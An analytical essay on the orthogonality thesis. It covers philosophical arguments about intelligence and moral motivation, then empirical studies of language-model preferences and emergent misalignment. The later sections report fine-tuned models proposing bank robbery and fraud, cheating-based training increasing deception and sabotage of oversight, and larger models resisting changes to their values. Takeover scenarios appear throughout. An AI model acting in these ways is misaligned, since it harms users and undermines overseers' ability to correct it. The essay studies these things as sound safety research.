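In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen argues that no intelligence could work in the real world if its values were kept separate from the rest of its thinking. He reasons that evolution shaped knowledge and values together because both helped organisms survive. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, the taste is both a judgement that the berry is bad and a prediction that eating it would cause illness. Eyesight also directs attention to dangers and opportunities and ignores much of the background.

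Heylighen thinks intelligence needs such filters because the number of possible plans grows so quickly. A chess player with about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns has 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Real life offers far more options than chess. AI researchers use the term "frame problem" for the difficulty of deciding what to ignore. According to Heylighen, organisms avoid this problem because their many evolved and learned values pick out what is relevant. He thinks a paperclip maximiser that judged everything by a single utility function would be overwhelmed.

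A capable agent can't examine every plan, but the filters it needs can come from its goal. AlphaZero's only goal in chess is to win. It learned to estimate how good a position is and which moves deserve attention, so it can choose strong moves after examining a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. A paperclip maximiser could likewise learn to notice wire shortages and ignore the colour of the factory walls. It would need many rules about what to pay attention to, but it could adopt all of them because they led to more paperclips.

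Heylighen might answer that chess has fixed rules, while an agent in the real world faces surprises that no single goal could prepare it for. He argues that people cope with surprises partly because their values conflict. When a hungry animal approaching food hears a twig crack, for example, fear immediately overrides hunger. But an agent with one final goal could also respond this way, since being eaten would stop it from achieving almost anything. It could have a quick rule for escaping danger without valuing survival for its own sake.

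Heylighen also argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to large language models, which learn to continue text written by humans. Because people's values influence what they write, the models absorb those values along with factual knowledge. He says a model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production would never propose using human flesh, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible continuation.

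This is a reason to expect such models to have more human-like values than an AI picked at random from all possible designs. But Heylighen also says that developers have to train models to refuse requests for bomb instructions, blackmail notes and ways to break into computers. This training would be unnecessary if a model's knowledge could serve only decent ends. He describes the models as taking their goals from their users, so the same knowledge can serve many different goals. That is closer to Bostrom's view than to Heylighen's account of living things, in which knowledge and values are inseparable.

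## Would a more intelligent agent discover what is morally right and act on it?

One hopeful reply to the orthogonality thesis is that a superintelligence would work out what is morally right, much as it would work out new mathematics, and then do it. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett describe an unspoken assumption that AI systems will become more moral as they become more intelligent. For this to happen, moral truths would have to exist, intelligence would have to lead to knowledge of them, and that knowledge would have to lead to action.

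### The argument from moral discovery

Suppose the workshop AI from the earlier example is deciding whether to melt the clinic's equipment to make paperclips. The argument that it would refuse goes as follows:

1. There are moral facts, which don't depend on what anyone thinks. One of them is that it would be wrong to melt the equipment.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover these facts.
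3. Any agent that knows an act is wrong is motivated not to do it.
4. This motivation would outweigh the agent's other goals.
5. A sufficiently intelligent AI would therefore leave the clinic alone.

The first premise is moral realism. The third is a strong form of moral internalism, the view that judging an act to be right or wrong necessarily motivates whoever makes the judgement. People often leave out the fourth, but without it the AI might be somewhat reluctant to melt the equipment and still do it.

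| Position | Premise it rejects | Why the AI might still melt the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Moral anti-realism | 1 | There is no moral fact for it to discover |
| Moral scepticism | 2 | It can't find out that this is wrong |
| Moral externalism | 3 | It knows that this is wrong but doesn't care |
| Weaker forms of internalism | 3 or 4 | Its moral motive is missing, or weaker than its desire for paperclips |

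*Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) cites a 2020 survey of philosophers that included specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and whether they can be true. About 65% of these specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real figure is probably lower. Most philosophers who believe in moral facts therefore probably reject or doubt internalism, which the argument also needs, though a survey can't settle whether they are right.

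*Against Coercion* (2026) accepts that an AI that is a genuine moral agent would follow objective values whatever its designers wanted, and would have a duty to disobey instructions that conflicted with those values. But this leaves open whether a highly intelligent system has to be a moral agent.

Lu (2026) writes in *Meta-ethics and AI* that, to have ethics of its own, an AI would need to be able to work out moral principles for itself, intend to do what they require, and revise them when it found inconsistencies. Lu asks what would follow if an AI had all three capacities, but doesn't claim that intelligence guarantees them. An AI with no intention of doing right might still be very good at working out what other people's principles imply.

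### Hume's theory of motivation

Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes it is raining will take an umbrella if they want to stay dry, while someone who enjoys getting wet may leave it at home. If moral beliefs work the same way, the workshop AI could believe that melting the equipment was wrong and do it anyway, unless it also wanted to avoid doing wrong. (This is a separate point from Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", which concerns what people can infer.)

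The philosopher John Danaher calls the opposing view the "motivating belief objection". *Superintelligence 9*, a reading-group post about Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quotes his account of it. According to the objection, some true beliefs motivate anyone who holds them, so if more intelligent agents have more true beliefs, a superintelligence must have certain goals and cannot have others.

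The objection fails if Hume is right. Bostrom gives three ways in which orthogonality could survive even if Hume is wrong.

The first is that an agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs. The workshop AI expected 960 clips if it melted the equipment and 600 if it didn't. If its belief that melting the equipment was wrong counted as much as losing 200 clips, it would still choose to melt it, because 760 is more than 600. Danaher expects committed moral realists to reply that moral beliefs would be the agent's strongest motives. But people often do things they believe are wrong, so realists would need to explain why no intelligent agent could do the same.

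Bostrom also suggests that an agent could be extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that would motivate it. Danaher finds this suggestion harder to refute than the first. An agent can be good at getting what it wants without having true beliefs about every subject, though designers would presumably want an AI to have true beliefs.

*The domain of orthogonality* replies that this would not work for goals that affect people. An AI that wanted to turn everyone into paperclips would have to predict how people would try to stop it, which would require understanding the morality that guides them. If moral truths motivate whoever understands them, the AI would then abandon the plan. The essay acknowledges some gaps in this reasoning. An implicit grasp of morality might not motivate the AI, and an AI might be so powerful that it had no need to predict people.

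More fundamentally, predicting what people think is right doesn't require agreeing with them. An atheist can predict what a religious neighbour will refuse to eat during a fast. People also have conflicting moral views, so an AI that predicted everyone well would have to understand views that can't all be true, and it couldn't act on all of them.

Bostrom's third suggestion is that a superintelligence might be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires. Danaher has trouble imagining this, partly because it is unclear what would count as corresponding to a belief. This reply is the least useful of the three, since defenders of orthogonality usually describe AI systems by what those systems predict and want.

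### Can an intelligent agent have irrational goals?

Parfit's example of a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays shows how someone could plan well and still ignore a reason that seems obvious. Given a choice between an agonising operation on Tuesday and a slightly painful one on Wednesday, the man chooses Tuesday. He knows how much each operation will hurt, that he will be the one in pain, and that "Tuesday" is only a name on a calendar. Parfit considers the choice irrational because the man prefers the worse of two pains for no reason.

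If the man became ten times better at predicting and planning, he would become better at moving his pain to Tuesdays, because his preference doesn't come from a mistake that better predictions would correct. Bostrom applies this distinction between being irrational and being unintelligent to ethics. Even if every fully rational agent would understand the moral facts and act on them, an agent might be excellent at choosing means and still lack the faculty needed to understand those facts.

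The man's indifference does create a practical problem. On Monday he would pay to move the operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, but on Tuesday morning he would dread the pain and pay to move it back. A dishonest hospital could take his money both times, though he could avoid this by making the Tuesday appointment impossible to change. A paperclip maximiser doesn't have this problem, because it always wants paperclips.

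*The domain of orthogonality* points out that the man would plan very badly if he wanted to minimise his suffering over his whole life. This is true, but a man who wanted that would care about Tuesdays. If he has both attitudes, his goals conflict, and we learn little about an agent with only one of them.

### Would general reasoning extend to ethics?

In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2023) draws a different conclusion from Parfit's example. Bentham's Bulldog argues that a being far more intelligent than any human would realise that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and would realise in the same way that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. It would then change its goal.

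Bentham's Bulldog thinks an AI is unlikely to become better only at choosing means, because one that could take over the world would need to reason well about almost everything. It would know calculus and that there can't be a married bachelor. If it could discover abstract truths like these, it would be strange if it couldn't discover moral ones. Similarly, evolution shaped people to reproduce but gave them general reasoning abilities, which they have used to criticise their own instincts.

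Bentham's Bulldog also warns against relying on the fact that people can imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser. They can also imagine a being that reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which it denies, yet we would still expect a very intelligent AI to accept evolution. This is a fair point about which agents are likely, but it doesn't refute weak orthogonality, since the imagined being might still be possible. Bentham's Bulldog is also cautious, giving the orthogonality thesis about a 50% chance of being true.

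I think the comparison with mathematics and science leaves out an important difference. An AI has a reason to correct its mistakes in those subjects because they make it worse at achieving its goal, but it has no similar reason to correct its ethics. An AI that got calculus wrong might build factories that fell down, and one that denied evolution would be surprised when bacteria became resistant to a drug. Either AI would make fewer paperclips as a result. But if the workshop AI never concludes that patients matter, it can still predict everything that happens to them and make just as many clips.

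One commenter on the essay compared moral assumptions to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, which seemed obvious until mathematicians found consistent geometries without it. The commenter argued that an intelligent being that didn't start by assuming happiness is good might likewise develop a consistent morality that people would find appalling. Bentham's Bulldog replied that moral knowledge comes from reflecting on the nature of things like pleasure.

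If so, an AI without feelings might have no way to acquire this knowledge. Bentham's Bulldog answers that an AI powerful enough to destroy the world would plausibly be conscious. Even if it weren't, it might infer from what others told it that pleasure is good, or try to become conscious to find out. But a paperclip maximiser would use resources to become conscious only if it expected to make more paperclips as a result.

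### Can an agent know what is right and not care?

Some people seem to understand morality without being moved by it. A commenter on the essay cited psychopaths, who may know what others expect of them but comply only when it suits them. Bentham's Bulldog replied that even psychopaths care about their own suffering, so an AI might at least come to care about its own pleasure. That alone would do little for the clinic's patients. Bentham's Bulldog thinks a fully rational AI would go further and see the distinction between itself and others as arbitrary. Another commenter objected that moving from self-interest to concern for others is the whole problem.

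Dung examines internalism with a similar example, a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives sound advice but has no inclination to do what is right. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist. A strong internalist can accept that the professor exists, but will say that the professor's statements about right and wrong aren't sincere moral judgements. Perhaps the professor uses "wrong" to mean "what other people call wrong".

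A superintelligence could be like the professor, saying that killing is wrong and then turning everyone into paperclips. Internalism would imply that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong. Dung calls this "not comforting", since the superintelligence could still kill people.

The argument from moral discovery assumes that a superintelligence would know what is right and that any agent with this knowledge would have some motive to act on it. Both premises must be true in the same sense of "know". If knowing what is right means being able to identify right acts and explain why they are right, a superintelligence would probably know what is right but might not be motivated to do it. If knowing requires a sincere judgement that includes the motive to act, an agent that knew what was right would have some motive to do it, but intelligence might not be enough to acquire that knowledge.

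Some philosophers would say moral understanding is an intellectual achievement that also motivates anyone who attains it. Yudkowsky calls this kind of view "universalist moral internalism". He asks what the paperclip maximiser would be missing if it could predict with extreme accuracy everything people will say about right and wrong. A critic could say it still lacks true understanding, but would also have to show that this lack puts it at a disadvantage.

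The philosopher Peter Railton comes closer to identifying such a disadvantage. In Dung's account, Railton cites evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths and suggests that people learn to respond to moral considerations as they learn to respond to other features of their surroundings, so removing one ability might seriously damage the other. Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from skill at moral reasoning. This reply is good if "responding" to moral considerations only means recognising them, but weaker if responding includes caring about them. But Railton doesn't claim that a superintelligence must be moral. His evidence mainly concerns how minds that learn tend to develop, so it bears more on the likelihood claim than on weak orthogonality.

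### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who warn of an AI catastrophe use "intelligence" in two different senses. They summarise the usual argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk to humanity.

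"Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?" argues that the standard case for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The first premise, that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, is about general intelligence, a greater version of what humans have. The second, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given goal. Each premise may be true in its own sense, but if the senses differ, it doesn't follow that AI is an existential risk.

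Müller and Cannon then try using the same sense of "intelligence" in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, Müller and Cannon find the second premise hard to believe, because people sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act accordingly, and a superintelligence should be able to do this too. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first premise becomes doubtful, because a program that considers only moves in Go is no threat. To become dangerous, it would have to realise, for example, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could think of this couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

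They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general must keep reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. But the general does all this to win the war, and might never ask whether it is worth winning. An agent can therefore think very broadly about its situation without questioning its final goal.

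Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals. But he argues that it would judge them by the goals it already had, so a paperclip maximiser would normally keep its goal, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people.

Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from concluding that it is true. A Go-playing superintelligence could consider the statement that killing everyone has "negative utility", meaning that it makes things worse. But if "utility" means games won, and the killing wouldn't affect those, the statement is false, and greater intelligence should make the AI less likely to believe it. Häggström compares the statement to the claim that the moon is made of green cheese.

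This reply depends on defining "utility" by the AI's own goal, which a moral realist would reject. Häggström therefore considers definitions that don't mention the AI's goal. Suppose "negative utility" means more violations of the Ten Commandments, or less pleasure and more suffering in the world. The AI could understand the moral claim that killing everyone would have negative utility in either sense, agree that it was true, and still not care.

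Häggström suggests that people change their goals partly because they are confused about what they want, and that this flexibility is not necessarily a sign of intelligence. He compares the maximiser's determination to that of a drug addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. The comparison is imperfect because many addicts wish they didn't want the drug.

Even so, I think Häggström has the stronger argument about equivocation. "General intelligence" can mean the ability to act effectively in many areas, or it can also include a tendency to revise one's final goals by some independent standard. A catastrophe would require only the first. Müller and Cannon themselves quote a definition of intelligence as the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Intelligence in this sense is both general and instrumental, so the word can have the same meaning in both premises.

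Müller and Cannon show that calling an AI generally intelligent doesn't establish that it will have one fixed goal. Humans are the best-known general intelligences, and they often seem to change their goals. Dung suggests that even humans may have some fixed final goals, such as their drives for food and oxygen, or that AI systems may differ from humans in this respect. Both suggestions could be true, but the definition of intelligence doesn't imply them.

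A broader definition of intelligence wouldn't remove the danger. Some philosophers prefer definitions that require an agent's ends to be reasonable, so a paperclip maximiser would not count as intelligent. Yudkowsky replies that if it can build Dyson spheres, vast structures for collecting a star's energy, it is equally powerful whatever people call it. But the narrower definition, which covers only capability, doesn't prove that such a system is possible.

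Müller and Cannon consider one assumption that might repair the argument for catastrophe: no goal is better than any other, so a superintelligence would have nothing to discover by reflecting on its goals. They think this assumption would also make it impossible to discuss whether human extinction would be bad. Häggström calls this a straw man, because he doubts moral realism but discusses ethics almost every day.

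The other assumption is that an AI could recognise that its goals were wrong and have no motivation to change them. Müller and Cannon say the argument would then no longer need orthogonality. But this assumption is one way for orthogonality to be true, since it allows an agent to have excellent moral insight and a terrible final goal.

### Would a moral superintelligence be safe?

Häggström uses the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" for the view that moral facts exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He is sceptical of this view but admits that, if true, it would undermine his reply to Müller and Cannon, in which he assumes that a superintelligence can keep a final goal such as making paperclips.

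Häggström concludes that people should treat the Tall Order as uncertain, which lowers the estimated risk without removing it. For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that it is true and would make AI safe, and a 10% risk of catastrophe if it is false. The overall risk is then 0.8 × 10% = 8%, only slightly below 10%. A person would therefore have to be very confident in the Tall Order before it made much difference to how carefully they designed an AI.

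An AI that discovered what is morally right and acted on it might still not be safe. Häggström recalls a passage in *Superintelligence* where Bostrom considers what would happen if the right thing to do were to create as much pleasure as possible. A moral superintelligence might then convert all the matter it could reach into whatever arrangement produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are probably far from the best arrangement, so it would convert people too. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and allow the rest of the accessible universe to be converted, but a superintelligence compelled to do what was best might not agree.

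Häggström also describes an intermediate possibility, which he credits to Armstrong. A superintelligence might revise its goal as it reflected until it reached one it would keep. If orthogonality is true, it could settle on almost any goal, while the Tall Order suggests that every superintelligence would settle on the same one. There might instead be a limited number of stable goals, and the one a system reached would depend on its starting goal. Designers would then need to work out which starting goals led to a good result.

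## Do training and selection tie goals to capability in practice?

The likelihood claim, that we can infer little about an AI system's goals from its intelligence, concerns the systems people actually build, so whether it is true depends on how they build them. The most capable systems today are large language models, and nobody writes a utility function into one. Developers start with a neural network that contains billions of adjustable numbers. They train it to predict text, which changes all of these numbers a little at a time, and then train it further on sample answers or with rewards until it behaves like a helpful assistant. The same numbers store the model's knowledge of chemistry and make it polite. Researchers therefore have to infer a model's goals, if it has any, from its choices or from patterns of activity inside the network.

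### Fitting a utility function to a language model

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) inferred models' preferences from their choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". Because some models favour one letter, the researchers asked each question in both orders and averaged the results.

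They then fitted a descriptive utility function to each model's choices. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, the method gives each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which measures how much that utility fluctuates. The probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution, or bell curve. Suppose the kayak has an average utility of 0, the fall in poverty has an average of 1, and each has a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the fall in poverty about 84% of the time. A program finds the averages and variances that best fit most of the choices, and the researchers check how well these predict the rest.

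The predictions were better for more capable models, as measured by MMLU, an exam that covers many academic subjects. The researchers also looked for circular preferences, like those of the academic who kept paying to swap contracts. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing lotteries at their expected utility. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

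The researchers also trained probes, simple statistical models, to predict each outcome's utility from activity inside the network. In larger models, the probes did almost as well as the fitted function. The network therefore contains information about how it will rank outcomes, though a probe can't show that the network uses this information when it chooses.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utility functions, which they call "utility convergence". This result matters most for the likelihood claim because, if it is real, we can infer something about a language model's preferences from knowing that it is highly capable. For example, larger models generally gave lower utility to outcomes in which an AI gained power by force. They were also more opposed to future changes in their own values, as Bostrom would expect of agents that protect their goals.

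But the models may be alike because their developers trained them on much the same text, as Mazeika and colleagues suggest. In that case, capability predicts preferences only among models trained on similar text. An equally capable model trained on very different text might have very different preferences, and comparing existing models can't rule this out.

Preferences were also fairly easy to change. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, while the share of open-ended questions on which it chose its highest-utility option fell slightly, from 36.6% to 30.0%. Developers can therefore push such a model's preferences towards a chosen target without rebuilding the model, whatever produced those preferences.

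### Do the answers depend on the question?

The most widely discussed result in *Utility Engineering* was that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this result came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries using two scales. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that offered it.

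This undermines the claim that GPT-4o has a strong preference between nationalities, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4o is impartial. Developers train models to give egalitarian answers to such questions, and a person with a hidden bias might also choose the neutral option. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny the preference if asked directly.

Trivial changes in format can also affect a model's answers. Khan and colleagues gave five models questions from international opinion surveys, and reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human surveys.

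A commenter on *Utility Engineering* objected that its prompts describe each option as an observation about the state of the world, so a model could think it was being asked which piece of news would be more welcome. Doctors save people from terminal illnesses every day, so one more case is hardly news, but an unexpected gift of $30 is. A model that read the question this way and chose the $30 would not be valuing the money above a life.

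Mazeika and colleagues tested some of these possibilities. GPT-4o and its smaller version ranked outcomes similarly when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question or relabelled the options. They argue that a model that always answers "A" is using the letter to express indifference. If it picks "A" ten times with the outcomes in each order, it has chosen each outcome ten times out of twenty, which they record as 50%. Counting such answers as indifference improved predictions of the model's other choices. This is a reasonable defence of the overall ranking, but the model may still have no settled preference between the outcomes in many pairs.

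Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, devised a harder test. They took 100 of the outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. A model that prefers a modest fall in poverty to some other outcome should prefer a large fall to that outcome at least as strongly. The models passed when their preference for an outcome never weakened as its versions became more desirable. On average they passed 59.5% of the time, although they almost always ranked the seven versions correctly when comparing them directly.

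The results for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 show no steady rise with scale.

| Model | Passed without reasoning first | Passed with reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering helped models of every size. Developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this may make the small models more consistent.

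A model that always rejected an outcome, however attractive the version, would pass the test. But a single small dip counts as a failure, and most of the curves rose overall, so the results don't show that models choose at random. They do cast doubt on the idea that coherence always grows with capability. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, a September 2026 paper, proposes that a single model may have several rankings and use different ones on different occasions.

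### Do the preferences affect what models do?

Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked models what they would prefer, without making them act on their answers. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models perform the tasks they chose. More capable models did have stronger and less circular preferences. They were also more averse to tedium. As capability rose, models offered a short or long version of a task increasingly favoured the short one for dull work, such as alphabetical sorting, compared with creative work, such as inventing metaphors.

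The models largely agreed about which kinds of question they would rather answer. The typical correlation between two models' rankings was 0.79, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For work from different industries, it was only about 0.5 to 0.6, and some pairs of models hardly agreed at all. On these tasks, models of similar capability tended to have similar preferences. This is evidence against the likelihood claim, at least for task preferences among current language models. It is weaker evidence about final goals, since a preference for metaphors over sorting reveals little about what a model would do with great power.

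Other evidence suggests that a fitted utility function may not describe a goal. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utility functions to seven models and correctly predicted 94.4% of their remaining choices. They then asked the models to write competition entries, which were essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures or translations. They told the models that if the entry won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, such as saving the lives of people of a certain nationality. The model had ranked some of these outcomes highly and others near the bottom.

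If the fitted function described what the models were trying to achieve, they should have written better entries for the outcomes they ranked highly. A panel of AI judges, who didn't know which outcome was at stake, preferred those entries only 51.2% of the time, about what chance would produce. The models were able to write better entries, since the judges preferred the results 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged the models to make an effort. The models also took the sponsor into account, since they wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful.

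These models may have doubted that the sponsor existed, or may treat good writing as part of their job regardless of who benefits. Either way, a function that accurately predicts a model's answers to "A or B" questions can fail to predict how hard the model will work for the outcomes it picks. The convergence Mazeika and colleagues found is therefore good evidence about how models answer such questions, but much weaker evidence about their goals.

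### Emergent misalignment

Another way to study a model's goals is to change its training and see what else changes. In their 2025 paper *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model a little further, on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that had a security flaw. Afterwards GPT-4o wrote insecure code and also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

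Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI and found that training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects had the same effect. After training on incorrect advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Control copies trained on correct answers to the same kinds of request did not become misaligned.

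The OpenAI team varied the training in several other ways.

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Bad advice given to a model without safety training | Broad misalignment |
| Rewards for bad advice, with no sample answers to copy | Broad misalignment |
| Cheating to earn reward on real coding tasks | No broad misalignment, but more deception and sabotage of oversight |
| A mixture of correct and incorrect answers | Depended on the share of incorrect answers |
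| 200 harmless examples after training on insecure code | Misalignment disappeared |

Replications in 2026 found effects of very different sizes. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), training on insecure code raised GPT-4o's rate of misaligned behaviour on all six tests, by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and 13.4 on a general test of alignment. But six of the open models it tested never showed the effect, and three others showed it in only one of two runs. By contrast, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that the open model OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice, up from less than 5%. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that insecure code made four large models less aligned, including the much newer Qwen3.5.

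Ordinary data can largely prevent the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed normal conversations into the harmful training data for six models. Only one became noticeably misaligned, giving misaligned answers about 18% of the time.

### What the effect implies for orthogonality

Emergent misalignment supports orthogonality in one respect, because the model's conduct changed far more than its abilities seem to have. A model that suggests robbing a bank still answers the question with a fluent list. The OpenAI team excluded incoherent answers, so the misaligned ones were not gibberish. It also seems unlikely that 200 harmless examples could restore a large amount of lost knowledge, so the model had probably kept most of its abilities throughout.

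However, fluency is only a rough measure of ability. A model could write well while getting worse at mathematics. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore proposes that researchers measure capability separately and count a change in behaviour as emergent misalignment only if it is real and occurs outside the subject of the training.

In the same experiments, training a model on insecure code also changed its answers to questions about money, health and power. This counts against the idea that developers can adjust one goal and leave the others alone. If the model's willingness to write insecure code were a separate component, the training would have changed only that. A developer who tried to give such a model one odd goal might give it many others too.

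These results connect a model's goals to one another more than to its capability. A model that gives bad advice about cars is more likely to give bad advice about money, but knowing how capable it is may not help much in predicting this. The results therefore contradict the idea that a model's goals are a random draw from all possible goals, but they don't show that more capable models have better or worse goals.

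### Why does one bad habit spread?

Most explanations begin with the text that models learn from. To predict what a novel's villain will say next, a model has to learn how villains behave in general. Fine-tuning on bad advice may teach it to answer as that sort of character, which would be easier to learn than giving harmful advice about cars and helpful advice about everything else.

The OpenAI team looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many features, each of which tends to represent a recognisable idea. From about 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after bad training. They then strengthened each one, observed how the model's behaviour changed, and selected the ten with the most control over misalignment. The most powerful was a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made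 the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Some reasoning models trained with rewards for bad advice also mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise concludes that fine-tuning uses characters the model has already learned.

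Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that activity inside a model before the harmful training could partly predict which questions it would later answer badly. They had little success using different training schedules to teach the model the narrow task without making it broadly misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) expresses doubt that explanations based on a few particular training sets will apply more widely.

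If the persona explanation is right, human writing makes some combinations of goals much more likely than others. For example, a model that is cruel about everything would be easier to produce than one that is kind except about cars. Heylighen was therefore partly right that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, but those values include the values of villains. Training on more text would make a model better at portraying both kind and cruel characters, but would not by itself determine which it became.

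### Would competition favour intelligence?

Competition between agents, as well as developers' choices, can influence which goals become common. In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, lumpenspace argues that competition among advanced agents would favour those that value intelligence for its own sake. He or she predicts that if all such agents are heading towards one goal, it is "neither human morality nor paperclips, but intelligence optimization itself".

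Lumpenspace's reason is that a trivial goal puts an agent at a disadvantage. As a paperclip maximiser learned more physics, it would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip. It would also have to reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips, while competing with agents that had no such attachment. Even a small disadvantage could decide a long contest. An agent that grew 1% less than its rival in each of 500 rounds would end up with less than 1% of the rival's resources.

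Lumpenspace accepts that a paperclip maximiser could study science as a means to more paperclips, but doubts that its goal would survive long reflection and unexpected events. The essay's evidence is that human drives for status and exploration, which evolved in small groups, now lead people to build rockets and particle accelerators. Human goals have broadened in this way, but people began with many drives and no single final goal, so their history is a poor guide to an agent that wants only one thing and can inspect its own program.

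Some readers replied that the essay doesn't challenge the orthogonality thesis as Yudkowsky states it. Even strong orthogonality is only about how hard a mind would be to build. It does not say that all goals are equally likely to emerge from competition, which one reader called "trivially false". Lumpenspace answered that the target was the claim that intelligence and goals are unrelated. The readers are right about the thesis, but the essay is still relevant to which goals are likely, since competition could make some much more common among capable agents.

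Whether it would favour intelligence in particular is less clear. Another commenter pointed out that ants are very successful without being clever, and that AI programs might copy themselves quickly and with few resources. Huge numbers of simple, varied agents could outcompete a few brilliant ones. Lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with humans to control the world, and that people could easily change an ant's environment faster than it could adapt. This is a good reply about contests for control, but it doesn't show that the winner must value intelligence as an end.

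Lumpenspace considers a different objection the strongest. A single AI might gain control before competition had much effect, and then prevent any rival from emerging. Lumpenspace responds that such an AI would still have to repair itself, supervise its copies and prepare for threats it couldn't foresee, all of which take intelligence. But it could do all this to protect its paperclips. Without rivals, an AI with a slightly inefficient goal would end up with fewer paperclips, but it might suffer no other loss.

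The essay lists findings that would count against its view, including capable models that keep their exact training targets as their understanding of the world changes. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models are more opposed to changes in their values, which is slight evidence against that view. However, the finding comes from answers to hypothetical questions, and none of the models was rewriting itself or competing to survive.

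### Learning from intermediate rewards

Jessica Taylor, who proposed the obliqueness thesis, gives a more concrete example of how goals and capability might be linked. She says that training an agent to beat the video game Minecraft fails in practice if researchers reward it only for winning. They do better by rewarding intermediate achievements, such as exploring and finding new resources.

Suppose winning takes ten discoveries in a row, and an untrained agent has a one in ten chance of making each. It would win about once in ten billion attempts, so it would almost never receive a reward to learn from. If the researchers also reward each discovery, the agent gets its first useful feedback after about ten attempts, and can then work on the next discovery.

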